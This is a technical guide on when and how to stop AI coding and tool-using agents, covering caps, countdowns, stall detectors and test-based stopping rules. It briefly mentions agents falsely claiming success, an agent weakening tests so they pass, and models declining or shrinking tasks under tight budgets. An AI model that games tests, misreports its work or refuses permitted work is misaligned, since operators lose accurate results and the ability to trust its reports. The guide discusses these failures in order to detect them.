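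Gao and Peng suggest that the countdown made Gemini more focused and therefore more successful. In one example, the capped agent fixed a bug in 35 turns, while the unrestricted one failed after 82 turns of faulty repairs. In ten runs of this task in each condition, the capped agent succeeded eight times and the unrestricted one four times. The difference is suggestive, but they acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant, and they picked the task because it showed the effect.

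The extension reduced costs by 6 to 24% compared with giving the agent the higher cap from the start, and the number of solved tasks hardly changed. An agent that finishes after 20 turns costs the same whether its cap is 52 or 64, so Gao and Peng's explanation that a high fixed cap wastes turns on easy tasks can't be complete. If the saving is real, it must come from how the agents reacted to a countdown that started lower, and an operator who grants extensions without showing the agent a countdown would be unlikely to see it.

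The reported turn counts also seem to leave out the repeated attempts. With a cap of 19 turns, three full attempts on each of the 63 tasks for which Gemini produced no patch would take 3,591 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. It is unclear whether the reported costs leave out these attempts too. If they do, the true savings are smaller, especially at the lowest cap.

### The same cap without a countdown

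Yang and colleagues got much less favourable results from a cap at the 75th percentile when they applied it to recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on tasks from the same benchmark. The cap saved 13 to 21% of the cost but lowered the solve rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. If the harness submitted whatever patch existed when the run reached the cap, the solve rate fell by at most 4.3 points for the same saving.

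The most likely reason for the gap is the countdown, which showed agents how many turns remained. Gao and Peng made a similar calculation for a cap without a countdown, using their own unrestricted runs and counting every run that went past the cap as a failure. At the 75th percentile, this gave solve rates of 63% for Claude and 54% for each of the other two models. Those are losses of 12, 9 and 8 points, all within the range that Yang and colleagues found. With the countdown, only three or four tasks per model ended without a patch, compared with 24 or 25 in the calculation.

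Yang and colleagues describe their test as applying the cap "as specified", but recordings of agents that had no countdown cannot show what a countdown would have changed. They decline to evaluate the extension because its message to the agent would alter the rest of the run, and the same objection applies to the countdown reminders.

Other differences in design probably contributed:

- Gao and Peng allowed up to three attempts, so an agent that ran out of turns could still succeed later. A recorded run has no second attempt.
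- They charged full price for all input, while Yang and colleagues priced cached input at a tenth, which makes the saving from a cap smaller.
- They tested three commercial models in one harness, while Yang and colleagues used a smaller open model with its extended reasoning switched off.
- They ran each condition once on 100 tasks. By the estimates of Yang and colleagues, even two runs per task on 100 tasks would reliably reveal only changes of about seven points or more.
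- The scoring rule that Yang and colleagues used for this comparison overlooked some of the agents' changes to the code. They later corrected it for their main results but not for the cap.

At the 75th percentile, Gao and Peng measured changes ranging from a loss of five points to a gain of two. Their sample was small, so these results are not good evidence that the cap is harmless. They are compatible with no effect, but also with a loss as large as the smallest one in the other study.

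An operator whose harness stops runs without warning should expect a cap at the 75th percentile of run length to lower the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. Such a cap stops a quarter of runs, many of which would have succeeded. In Gao and Peng's unrestricted runs, Claude solved 12 of the 25 tasks that went past the 75th percentile, compared with 63 of the 75 shorter ones. A limit therefore needs to be a good deal higher if the agent gets no warning of it.

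### Whether the next turn is worth its cost

Choosing a cap by percentile determines how many runs it will stop, but not whether stopping them saves more than it loses. The agent should continue while p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that a run still going will succeed on its next turn, V is the value of a success, and c is the cost of the turn, including any expected damage.

If the next turn has a 2% chance of completing a task worth $20, it is worth 40 cents. In the uncached cost example above, where the history grows by 1,500 tokens per turn, turn t costs 3 + 0.45t cents. Turn 82 costs 39.9 cents and turn 83 costs 40.35 cents, so the run should stop after turn 82. The run has cost about $17.77 by then, but this doesn't affect the decision because stopping would not recover that money.

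With caching, each turn after the first costs about 1.11 + 0.045t cents, and the same rule allows 864 turns, which is far too many. By then the history would have grown to about 1.3 million tokens, more than many models can accept. Also, if every turn had a 2% chance of success, only about one run in 40 million would still be unfinished. A run that has lasted this long is almost certainly stuck, and its chance of success on the next turn is close to zero.

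The chance of success on the next turn usually falls during a run, even if the agent works equally well throughout, because the solvable tasks finish and the impossible ones remain. Suppose half of all tasks have a 4% chance of success on every turn and the other half are impossible. The average chance on the first turn is again 2%. After 30 turns without success, only 23% of the remaining tasks are solvable, and the average chance on the next turn is 0.9%. The rule now stops the run after turn 32 without caching and after turn 71 with it, so caching makes the run about twice as long instead of ten times as long.

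In practice, the chance of success falls at different rates as a run gets longer. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) found that successful runs typically stayed below 20,000 tokens and that runs with longer histories succeeded less often. This may be because long histories confuse the model or because hard tasks take longer, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, by contrast, the number of steps in a run was only weakly correlated with its score when the model stayed the same (−0.15 to +0.17). An operator should therefore estimate the chance of success from the agent's own records.

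A sample rarely contains enough successes to estimate the chance of success at each turn, so it is better to group turns in tens. Suppose 100 of 400 runs are still going after turn 40, and 12 of them succeed in the next ten turns. In the uncached example, those turns cost at most $2.35 per run, or $235 for all 100. That is just under $20 per success, so a ceiling of 50 turns barely pays for itself if a success is worth $20. The chance of success has to be calculated from the 100 runs still going, because dividing by all 400 would make it look like a quarter of its true value.

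Looking only one turn ahead can stop a run too early, because some turns only help later ones succeed. An agent that repairs software has to read the code first, and its chance of success on those turns is zero, so the rule, applied literally, would stop the run before its first turn. If the agent reads for ten turns and then has a 30% chance of success on the eleventh, the eleven turns cost 63 cents without caching and have an expected return of six dollars. The operator should therefore check whether the expected return from any longer stretch, such as the next 10 or 50 turns, exceeds its total cost. Looking one turn ahead is enough if the chance of success can only fall and the cost per turn can only rise, because once a turn isn't worth its cost, no later turn will be.

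The rule can continue for too long when there is something better to try than giving up, but never when giving up is the only alternative. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, used recorded runs to simulate a system in which a small model tries each task first. If it fails or reaches a time limit, a larger model starts the task from the beginning. Over 466 tasks, this system used graphics processors 16.4% less than using the larger model for everything, without lowering the solve rate. The small model tended to finish the tasks it could solve within the limit, so running out of time was a reasonable sign that a task needed the larger model.

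When a larger model restarts the tasks that a small model doesn't finish within its limit, the operator has to weigh giving the small model more turns against starting the larger model right away. The small model's limit can be lower than its own records would suggest, because a task that reaches the limit gets a second chance. Zhou and colleagues recorded only one run per model and task. They note that tasks which start twice take longer, so they recommend the method more for work that someone reviews later than for users who are waiting for an answer.

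## Detecting that the work is finished or stalled

A ceiling based on past runs cannot distinguish a finished agent from a stuck one, so the harness has to examine the work itself. The table lists five criteria for doing this and the two ways each can go wrong. A false stop ends a run that would have succeeded, and a missed stop lets the agent continue for no benefit.

| Criterion | Input | Decision rule | False stop | Missed stop |
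|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared completion | The model's reply | Stop when the model asks for no tool or answers that it is done | The model claims success too early | The model keeps checking finished work |
| Passing check | Test results, or the verdict of a separate checker | Stop when the check passes | The check overlooks a fault that the agent would have fixed later | The check rejects good work, or the agent never runs it |
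| Stable output | The file or draft after each turn | Stop after a set number of turns without a change | The agent is still reading before its next edit | The agent keeps making cosmetic edits |
| Repeated action | Recent tool calls and errors | Stop when the same call or error recurs a set number of times | The agent is waiting for a slow job | The agent rewords a call that keeps failing |
| No milestone | A list of intermediate goals | Stop after a set number of observations without reaching a new goal | The agent takes a valid route that the list leaves out | The agent reaches easy goals but can't complete the task |

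Stable output is the most ambiguous of these signals, because a file stops changing both when the agent has finished and when it is stuck. It is more useful when combined with a check, as in the following rule.

### How much work follows a passing test

Yang and colleagues measured what programming agents do after their code first passes a test. They used about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, in the mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent harnesses. They recovered earlier versions of each patch by rerunning the recorded commands in an isolated copy of the repository, without calling the model, and saving the patch after every command. For newer runs, they saved these versions during the run. They then scored each distinct patch with the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never sees, and added up the cost to that point. They could then see when a patch became correct,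 whether later edits broke it, and how much the remaining work cost.

The final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. That is good evidence that the method works, although an intermediate patch could still differ without affecting the final one.

A stopping rule in deployment has no access to hidden tests, so it has to rely on self-tests. The study defines a self-test as a command that runs the repository's own tests after the agent has changed the code. With Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 60% of runs. The agent then ran 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 90% of runs, and the agent ran another 44 to 51 commands, which accounted for 66% of the cost. Most of this work was further testing, writing new test scripts and cleanup. In mini-SWE-agent, 80 to 87% of runs with a passing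 self-test ended with the same patch that had passed.

Stopping mini-SWE-agent the first time the tests passed cut its cost by 24 to 31%, but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. A more cautious rule, called "twice passed", stops the agent only after the tests have passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, this rule cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point.

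Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the rule safe only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than two points. The interval included larger losses, so they could not establish non-inferiority, meaning that any loss is smaller than a chosen margin. The rule had passed this test in their first analysis, with an estimated loss of zero, but failed after they corrected the scoring to include changes that the agent had staged for a commit.

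Whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of a solved task. If a full run costs two dollars, the rule saves 46 cents per run. That justifies losing one point of accuracy as long as a solved task is worth no more than $46. If the true loss is three points, which the data may not rule out, the threshold falls to about $15.

### Why the same rule costs some agents more

The loss from stopping early depends on what the agent would have done next. If the rule never stops a run, it changes nothing. It also makes no difference to success if it stops a run whose patch would have stayed the same. Only runs that the rule stops and whose patch would have changed can affect the result, and Yang and colleagues use this to split the change in the solve rate into three factors:

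Change in solve rate = −r × u × d

- r is the share of all runs that the rule stops.
- u is the share of those runs whose final patch would have differed from the patch at the stop.
- d is the net repair per change. If 100 patches change after the stop, and the changes fix 15 faulty patches but break 5 correct ones, d is 0.10.

Suppose the rule stops half of all runs and d is 0.1. If 40% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch, the loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 20 solved tasks per 1,000 runs. If only 10% would have changed it, the loss is 0.5 percentage points, or 5 solved tasks per 1,000 runs.

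The share of stopped runs that would have changed their patch explains most of the difference between the two harnesses. In SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule stopped 88% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs, 40% of those would have changed their patch, and d was 0.08. Multiplying these gives the observed loss of 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, d was nearly the same at 0.07, but only 10% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch. The loss there was 0.3 points over all runs, including those used to design the rule. The rule also saved far more in SWE-agent (54% of the cost), so an operator who puts a low value on each solved task might still prefer to use it there.

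For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, d was −0.18. Its later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the solve rate by 0.9 points and cut the cost by 13.5%. For Qwen3-Coder, the Gemma-4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash, r was at most 6% because the repository's tests rarely passed during their runs, so the rule could have almost no effect on their results.

An operator can measure r, u and the saving from ordinary logs, but measuring d requires a reliable verdict on both the earlier and the final version. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the average d of other agents. Their predictions were more accurate than simpler ones, but not significantly, and they failed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because its d had the opposite sign. It is therefore safer to estimate d from a modest hand-checked sample than from another agent's numbers.

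Waiting for more passes before stopping can also reduce the loss. In SWE-agent, stopping after four passes on the same patch still saved 32 to 35% of the cost and lost at most 0.6 points. In mini-SWE-agent, waiting longer rarely improved the result enough to justify the added cost. These results all come from open models working on Python repositories with extended reasoning mostly switched off, so the best number of passes could be different for a commercial model.

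### What a passing test proves

A wrong patch can pass a self-test that doesn't exercise the fault. Yang and colleagues found that hidden tests rejected the patch in about 30% of the runs with a passing self-test. In 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, 72% of patches were correct when the agent ran the file or module the hidden tests belong to, compared with 60% when it ran other tests from the repository or only its own script. Running the relevant tests helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct patch.

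Stopping at one of these misleading passes usually did not worsen the result, because the agent would not have fixed the patch anyway. In mini-SWE-agent, 25 to 34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a faulty patch at that point, but only 2 to 6% later reached a correct one. The operator still receives a faulty patch in the remaining cases, so a passing self-test is a better reason to stop the run than to accept the patch.

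Scripts that the agent writes are a weaker signal than the repository's tests. Yang and colleagues counted any Python script that finished without an error as a passing check. Stopping at the first such check lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by 8.7 points, and waiting for two passing checks on the same patch lowered it by 5.7. This is probably because the same model writes the code and the script, so if it misunderstands the task, both can contain the same mistake. A script may also show only that the program runs. The looser rule did raise Gemma-4-26B-A4B's score by 2.2 points, because many of its runs otherwise ended at the step or context limit.

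An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass by weakening them. Before accepting a patch, the operator should run the tests from a copy that the agent can't change, including some the agent has never seen.

### Asking the model whether it is finished

Instead of counting tests, a harness could prompt the model to either submit or continue. Yang and colleagues did this at the first passing self-test in 439 cases, and Qwen3.6-27B submitted in only 6 to 7% of them. It mostly issued another test command instead of answering. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it continued, its patch was already correct. Changing the original instructions to tell the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4% of the cost.

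Using the same model as a separate checker, in a fresh conversation with only the task, the patch and the test output, worked somewhat better and saved 14.0%. On the same runs, the twice-passed rule saved 20.8% with the same small loss in solved tasks. The checker was too cautious and flagged 160 of 272 already correct patches as needing more work.

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) got better results by giving the model a similar task that the agent had already solved. The method, experience-driven early termination, stores a short summary of every solved task, including the main steps and the reasons for trusting the solution, and retrieves the most similar summary for each new task. After each code change or test run, the model rates its confidence that the patch is sufficient, and work on that patch ends if the score is above a threshold.

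For agents that write several patches and choose among them, the method also rates each finished patch. It stops the search after a high score, because another patch is unnecessary, or after a low score, because another is unlikely to help.

The test covered the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three agents (Agentless, mini-SWE-agent and Trae Agent) and two models (GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2). The stored experience came from 207 other tasks. Costs fell by 19 to 55%, averaging 31.8%, and the solve rate fell by at most 0.2 points. Depending on the agent and model, 64 to 93% of patches with confidence scores above 90 were correct, compared with 9 to 14% of those with scores below 40.

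Without the stored experience, Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini saved 59% of the cost instead of 28%, but solved 10.4 percentage points fewer tasks. GPT-5-mini therefore tended to stop too early when it had nothing to compare its work with, whereas Qwen3.6-27B tended to stop too late. Operators need to find out whether a model tends to stop too early or too late before relying on its judgment to end a run.

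Part of the benefit may come from choosing better patches rather than from stopping earlier. Agentless follows a fixed workflow, so the method affects only how many patches it writes and which one it submits. Its solve rate was still over seven percentage points higher with the method than without it. An operator with few solved tasks on record would have less to retrieve. Guo and colleagues tested 50 tasks from repositories absent from the stored experience, and the cost fell from $12.70 to $9.60 while the solve rate stayed at 14%. That rate is only seven tasks, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

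Operators who can train their own model can also teach it when to stop. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off when the tests had passed twice. The model then stopped by itself on new tasks, saving 30% with an average loss of 1.2 points over six rounds of training. When they instead cut the training runs at random earlier commands, the model learned to stop before finishing and solved only 2.2% of tasks.

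### Repeated calls and repeated errors

Stopping finished work accounts for about half of the possible saving. Yang and colleagues calculated that stopping every run at the best point, chosen with perfect hindsight, would cut the cost of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent by 75% without losing a solved task. Stopping as soon as the patch is correct contributes 39 percentage points, and abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed contributes the other 36. No real rule could come close to the full saving, since it would have to recognise after one command which runs will fail, but even a small part of those 36 points would be worth having.

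*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen ways that multi-agent systems fail. In one, agents repeat steps they have already completed. In another, they fail to recognise when the work should end. These need different detectors, because agents that don't recognise the end of a task may do something new on every turn. The taxonomy also includes premature termination, which a stall detector with too low a threshold would make more frequent.

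The simplest stall detector compares tool calls. In 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent for the command line, treated five identical calls in a row as a loop. It also looked for repeated passages in the model's text and, in runs longer than 30 turns, periodically asked a model whether the agent was stuck. Comparing calls takes almost no computation, but it misses loops in which the agent changes one character or alternates between two failing commands. It can also stop an agent that is correctly checking once a minute whether a long build has finished. Operators should exempt status checks or give them a higher threshold.

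Comparing errors catches agents that keep changing the command but get the same error. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce each failed output to a signature, which is its first error line without numbers, memory addresses and file paths. They found that a repeated signature alone is a poor reason to stop. In 60 recorded runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, stopping at the first repetition would have ended 9 of the 10 failed runs, but also 36 of the 50 successful ones.

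Their controller therefore uses repetition only to trigger a closer look:

1. After each tool call, a simple rule looks for repeated errors, a high density of errors or an unusually long run. A run counts as unusually long if it exceeds the 90th percentile of earlier successful runs in the same repository by more than a quarter.
2. If the rule finds any of these, a model reviews the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. The agent continues if the verdict is uncertain.
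3. The first time the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the controller sends the agent a summary of what it has been doing and asks it to try a different approach.
4. If the pattern returns and the model again judges the agent to be stuck, the controller ends the run.
5. At 2.5 times the length threshold, the controller ends the run whatever the model's verdict, but only if there are many edits, at least six errors and frequent repetition of earlier errors.

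In one example, the agent edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. After a message from the controller, it ran the relevant tests and finished on turn 31, while the same agent without the controller needed 42 turns. Redirecting the agent before stopping it is sensible because many successful runs contain repeated errors. If the controller wrongly judges that the agent is stalled, it sends an unnecessary message instead of ending a run that would have solved the task.

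Li and colleagues tested this guard by itself on 277 SWE-bench tasks from six repositories, using Claude Code. It reduced cost by 7.1% with Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The solve rate rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet 5 and fell by 1.4 with Opus 4.8, so the guard's effect on success is unclear. They also report savings of 18.4 to 30.9% from combining the guard with removing unused tools and giving the agent facts about the repository. The guard saves little by itself partly because it ends fewer than one in twenty runs.

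Setting the length threshold requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. In the experiment, the benchmark's grader provided this information. An operator who relied on the agent's closing messages instead would also count runs in which the agent falsely claimed success, and the threshold would reflect how long the agent takes to stop rather than how long it takes to solve a task.

### No progress towards a milestone

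An agent can make no progress without repeating itself, for example by opening one irrelevant file after another. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress against a list of milestones. Before the run, a model drafts several plans from the task description and the available tools. The system keeps the milestones that appear in most of the valid plans and the order in which the agent must reach them. During the run, a milestone counts only if the agent has already reached all its prerequisites. After 16 observations without a new milestone, the system declares a stall.

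The threshold of 16 is ambiguous because it could count actions or events. The method's description refers to consecutive actions, but one action can produce three observed events (the tool call, its result and the agent's return of control). If the threshold counts events, the agent may have only five or six actions to make progress instead of 16. Anyone reusing the threshold should first decide which unit to count.

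Shi and colleagues applied their stopping rules to recorded runs of four models on 39 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 509 scenarios from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with messages, calendars, contacts and payments. Together, the rules cut the number of steps by 17.74% in ToolSandbox and 8.40% in SWE-bench Pro. Stall detection accounted for 4.53 percentage points of the cut in ToolSandbox and 4.86 in SWE-bench Pro. Most of the rest in ToolSandbox came from halting dangerous actions, such as deleting data that the agent can't restore.

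The number of steps a detector saves does not measure how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. For example, a detector that stopped every run after its first action would save nearly all the steps. Before using a detector, an operator should apply it to recorded runs and count how many successful ones it would have stopped.

The quality of the milestones limits what this detector can do. In a comparison with expert-written lists for ToolSandbox, 84% of the tool operations in the generated lists were correct, and the generated lists included 82% of the operations the experts considered necessary. If other milestones depend on an unnecessary one, an agent that rightly skips it gets no credit for the milestones that depend on it, so the detector may stop the agent just as it is about to finish.

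### When a costly check is worth running

Some checks take too much time or money to run after every change. A full test suite may take an hour, and an expert reviewer may charge for each review. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of such a check as a decision under uncertainty. Let b be the probability that the current solution is correct, R the value of a correct solution, and C the cost of the full check. In this model, a solution earns its value only after the full check confirms it. Running the check now is therefore worth bR − C, which is positive only if b is greater than C/R.

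A cheaper check can move b in either direction. Suppose a correct solution is worth $20, the full check costs $8, and b is 30%. Running the full check right away has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 − 8, or minus two dollars, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose a quick test passes 90% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

b = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 66%

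The full check is then worth about $5.17. The quick test passes 41% of the time, so running it first is worth 41% of $5.17, or $2.12. If the quick test costs less than that, the operator should run it and continue to the full check only if it passes. A quick test that passed 90% of both correct and incorrect solutions would leave b at 30% and be worth nothing.

The controllers in the study can also ask the model for a new version, which may fix a faulty solution or break a correct one. Papamarkou and colleagues estimated the probability of each outcome, and the reliability of each quick check, from earlier solutions with known results. They tested the controllers with six models on nine coding benchmarks, which ranged from short functions to repairs in large repositories.

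The best policy depended mainly on the cost of the full check. When the check cost less than about a tenth of the value of a correct solution, checking everything was best. When it cost between a tenth and the full value, running the public tests first and continuing only if they passed usually did as well as the Bayesian controllers or slightly better. The Bayesian controllers did best when the full check cost about as much as a correct solution was worth, or more.

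That last result is less impressive than it sounds. If the check costs more than a correct solution is worth, bR − C is negative even for a solution that is certain to be correct, so much of the advantage over checking everything must come from skipping the check. The approach is more useful when the full check has a high cost that is still below the value of a correct solution, and when the operator has several imperfect quick checks to combine. A syntax check rarely helps. On three of the benchmarks, correct and incorrect solutions passed it at rates within ten percentage points of each other, because current models almost always write code that runs.

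For most operators, if the tests take a few seconds, the harness should run all of them whenever the agent submits. If they take an hour, the harness should first run a quick test that has separated good from bad solutions in the past.

### Tasks without a test

Many tasks have no test that passes when the work is complete. In customer service, the operator can still check parts of the result. For example, a harness can compare the agent's closing message with the database and keep the run going if the agent reports a refund that the database doesn't show. This catches false claims like those in Advani's study, but not a refund for the wrong order. Detecting that error requires knowing the correct outcome, which in real use depends on what the customer wants and what company policy allows.

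Stall detectors need adjusting for conversations too. In 82 of the 509 ToolSandbox scenarios that Shi and colleagues used, the request lacks necessary information, and the right response is to ask a question or decline. An agent that does so may reach no milestone. The harness should therefore pause its count while the agent waits for an answer, and treat a justified refusal as a valid ending.

It is harder to tell when research is finished because the agent can always search for more. An operator can check that the report answers every question in the request and that each cited source exists and supports the claim, but these checks reveal little about what the report leaves out. Searching code for security flaws has the same problem, since no test can show that the agent has found them all. In experiments by Li and colleagues, unmodified agents scored 17.5 to 21.6% on ReposVul, a set of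 known vulnerabilities, using a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. The scoring was strict because an agent had to name the exact line, but the agents still ended their audits with most of the flaws either unreported or assigned to the wrong line.

For open-ended research, stable output is often the best stopping criterion. The harness could stop the agent when its last five searches have neither added a relevant source nor changed a conclusion. This fails if all five searches were variations of the same query, so the harness should first prompt the agent to search from a different angle. The controller in *TokenEconomizer* similarly redirects an agent before stopping it.

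A separate model can also judge whether a report or a conversation is complete, but the operator should measure how often it accepts unfinished work and how often it sends back finished work. This requires people to review a sample of the results it accepted and a separate sample of those it sent back. A single accuracy figure can hide one of these errors. The cautious checker that Yang and colleagues tested would have looked excellent on a sample of faulty patches, even though it sent back more than half of the correct ones.

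## Ending a run at its limit

Even with good checks and stall detectors, some runs will reach a limit. The agent may be halfway through an edit or have done most of the job without submitting anything. How much of the work is kept depends on what information the agent had about the limit beforehand and on what the harness does with an unfinished run.

### Telling the agent how much is left

An agent that doesn't know its limit can't save its last turns for submitting its work. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited mini-SWE-agent to 120 commands and five dollars per requirement. Agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring the code and submit nothing, so the researchers added the number of commands used so far to every tool result. They scored whatever file existed when the agent stopped, so an agent that had written an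 early draft could still get credit after a cut-off, but one without a file failed every test. The researchers give no figures for runs without the count, so it is unclear how much the count helped.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of telling an agent its budget and found no benefit. In the main test, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B repaired short faulty programs with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Runs without this cap had only a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Because any added sentence can change how a model behaves, one group of runs received a neutral sentence of the same length as the budget announcement. Each condition had 544 runs.

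| Cap | Added sentence | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| None | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Enforced | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Enforced | Neutral | 60.7% | 992 |
| Enforced | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Announcing the budget raised the solve rate by 4.4 percentage points over a silent cap, but the neutral sentence raised it by 7.2 points. The announcement therefore did 2.8 points worse than the neutral sentence (95% confidence interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7), though it would have looked helpful if compared only with the silent cap. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral line (58.0% compared with 58.7%). This weakens the case that Gao and Peng's countdown explains their good results, since they had no neutral reminder to compare it with.

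The finding may not apply to agents that explore before they deliver. In Nabi and colleagues' harness, the model returned a complete program on every turn, which was tested immediately. The agent couldn't fail to submit, and with only two attempts it had little to plan. Ma and colleagues gave their agents up to 120 commands and required them to create the file themselves. A countdown is more likely to help there, where work counts only if the agent submits it.

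*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* reports that search agents get better results when they are told their budget. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was not told, it made an average of 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.24 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. Raising the limit for such an agent may therefore not improve its results.

Agents that know their budget can also wait until their last action to answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents whose information source kept failing. Agents told they had eight actions typically answered on the eighth, and those told they had sixteen typically answered on the sixteenth. The larger budget roughly doubled their calls to the failing source without making them more successful. An operator who tells an agent about a generous limit may therefore pay for the full number of actions.

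A countdown also doesn't show how much work remains, and models estimate this poorly. According to *BAGEN* (2026), they underestimate it more often than they overestimate it, so an agent with ten turns left may start a repair that takes twenty. Their predictions that the budget would be too small were more useful. Stopping at the first such prediction saved a lot of the budget on failed runs and, for most combinations of model and benchmark, rarely ended a run that would have succeeded. An operator could use the same prediction to have the agent start wrapping up early.

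### Anthropic's advisory countdown

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature in which the company's servers show the model a countdown. The operator sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message. Reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers each count once, even though every request sends the history again. In the earlier cost example, 50 turns would use roughly 75,000 tokens of this budget, not counting the opening prompt. They would use about 2.35 million under a limit that counts the repeated history, so a number chosen for one kind of budget would be far off for the other.

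The model may continue after the countdown ends when stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing it, so the countdown doesn't replace an enforced limit. Anthropic does enforce a maximum on output tokens, but it applies to each request separately, and a run can contain many requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a model with a clearly insufficient budget may decline the task, cut its scope drastically or stop early with a partial result. Its example was a budget of 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens. It advises operators to raise the budget before looking for other causes of unexpected refusals.

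A model can wrap up too soon if the operator's software sends the full history and also subtracts tokens already used from the budget, because the same tokens then count twice. Operators should subtract only the tokens from messages their software has removed from the history. Anthropic recommends first measuring token use without a budget, then setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile, which is enough for nearly all runs.

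### What the calling software receives

Development kits differ in what they return at a limit and in how much of the run the operator can still use.

| Kit or interface | What it returns | What the operator can still use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, by default | An exception called MaxTurnsExceeded | Items generated before the limit, if the software reads them from the exception |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, with a handler | An answer that the operator prepared | Whatever the handler saves or includes in the answer |
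| Claude Agent SDK | A result labelled error_max_turns or error_max_budget_usd, with the cost and session identifier but no final text | The session, which the operator can resume |
| Claude server-side tools | An unfinished response with the stop reason pause_turn | The unfinished turn, if the software sends the response back unchanged |
| Strands Agents | A stop reason such as limit_turns | The conversation, including the results of all requested tools |

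An exception is easy to notice but can leave the operator with no output. In the OpenAI forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer described agents that reached the limit during a series of tool calls. The developer could not retrieve a final answer or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. Catching the exception and trying one more round only raised it again. In another post, *Errors received with Agents SDK*, a developer complained that an agent sometimes used all 50 of its turns and that the trace panel did not explain why.

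The work in the first case may not have been lost. According to third-party documentation from Tessl, the exception in OpenAI's Python kit can carry the items the run had generated. An operator using that kit should save these items as soon as the exception occurs. If the agent makes refunds, they may be the quickest way to find out what it has already done.

A handler replaces the exception with an answer. OpenAI's sample handler returns "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." This is adequate for an agent that only reads documents, but it is misleading if the agent has already issued a refund, because the customer may assume that nothing happened and ask again. The answer also arrives as ordinary final output, so the operator's records may count the run as a success unless the handler logs that the run hit its limit. The sample also keeps the message out of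 the conversation history, so if the customer replies, the model's input won't include the message the customer read.

In Anthropic's kit, the field for the final text exists only after a success, so the caller has to check the label before reading it. When a call that handles a single prompt hits its limit, the kit delivers the result and then raises an error. Software that doesn't catch the error can crash just after receiving the session identifier it needs to resume.

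To continue from pause_turn, the software sends the paused response back with the same tools and no new user message. If the agent was working in a container, an isolated workspace on the vendor's servers, the software must also send the container's identifier. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, the next request starts a new container and the earlier files are lost. Anthropic's sample function returns only the last response, which contains the final part of the work. After five requests, that response may still be paused, so the software should check the stop reason again before showing it to anyone.

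Strands Agents checks its limits before each new turn. By then, all the tools requested on the previous turn have finished, so the history has a result for every call and the operator can continue from it. This is the best of these defaults for an agent that changes things outside the conversation. Token use can exceed the limit by one response, as spending can with Anthropic's money budget. If a response reaches its maximum length, Strands Agents raises an exception but keeps the partial message in the history.

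### From the warning to the handover

None of these endings ensures that the agent reports what it has done, so the operator has to build that in.

1. Reserve turns for the ending. The agent needs time to check its actions, write a note and send a final message. The reserve rarely affects runs that normally end early. In the programming tournaments that Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) describe in *CodeClash*, the cap was 30 turns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually used 23 per round, and GPT-5 and o3 about 15. During the reserve, the harness should block every tool that changes something, except the one that saves the note. This is more reliable than a countdown, because it works even if the model ignores the warning.

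2. Let the current action finish, or undo it. The harness should stop between turns where it can. A time limit that kills the process during a payment leaves the operator unsure whether the money has moved. For files, the harness can restore the last working version. Many outside actions have no clean reversal, so the harness should let them finish and record the result.

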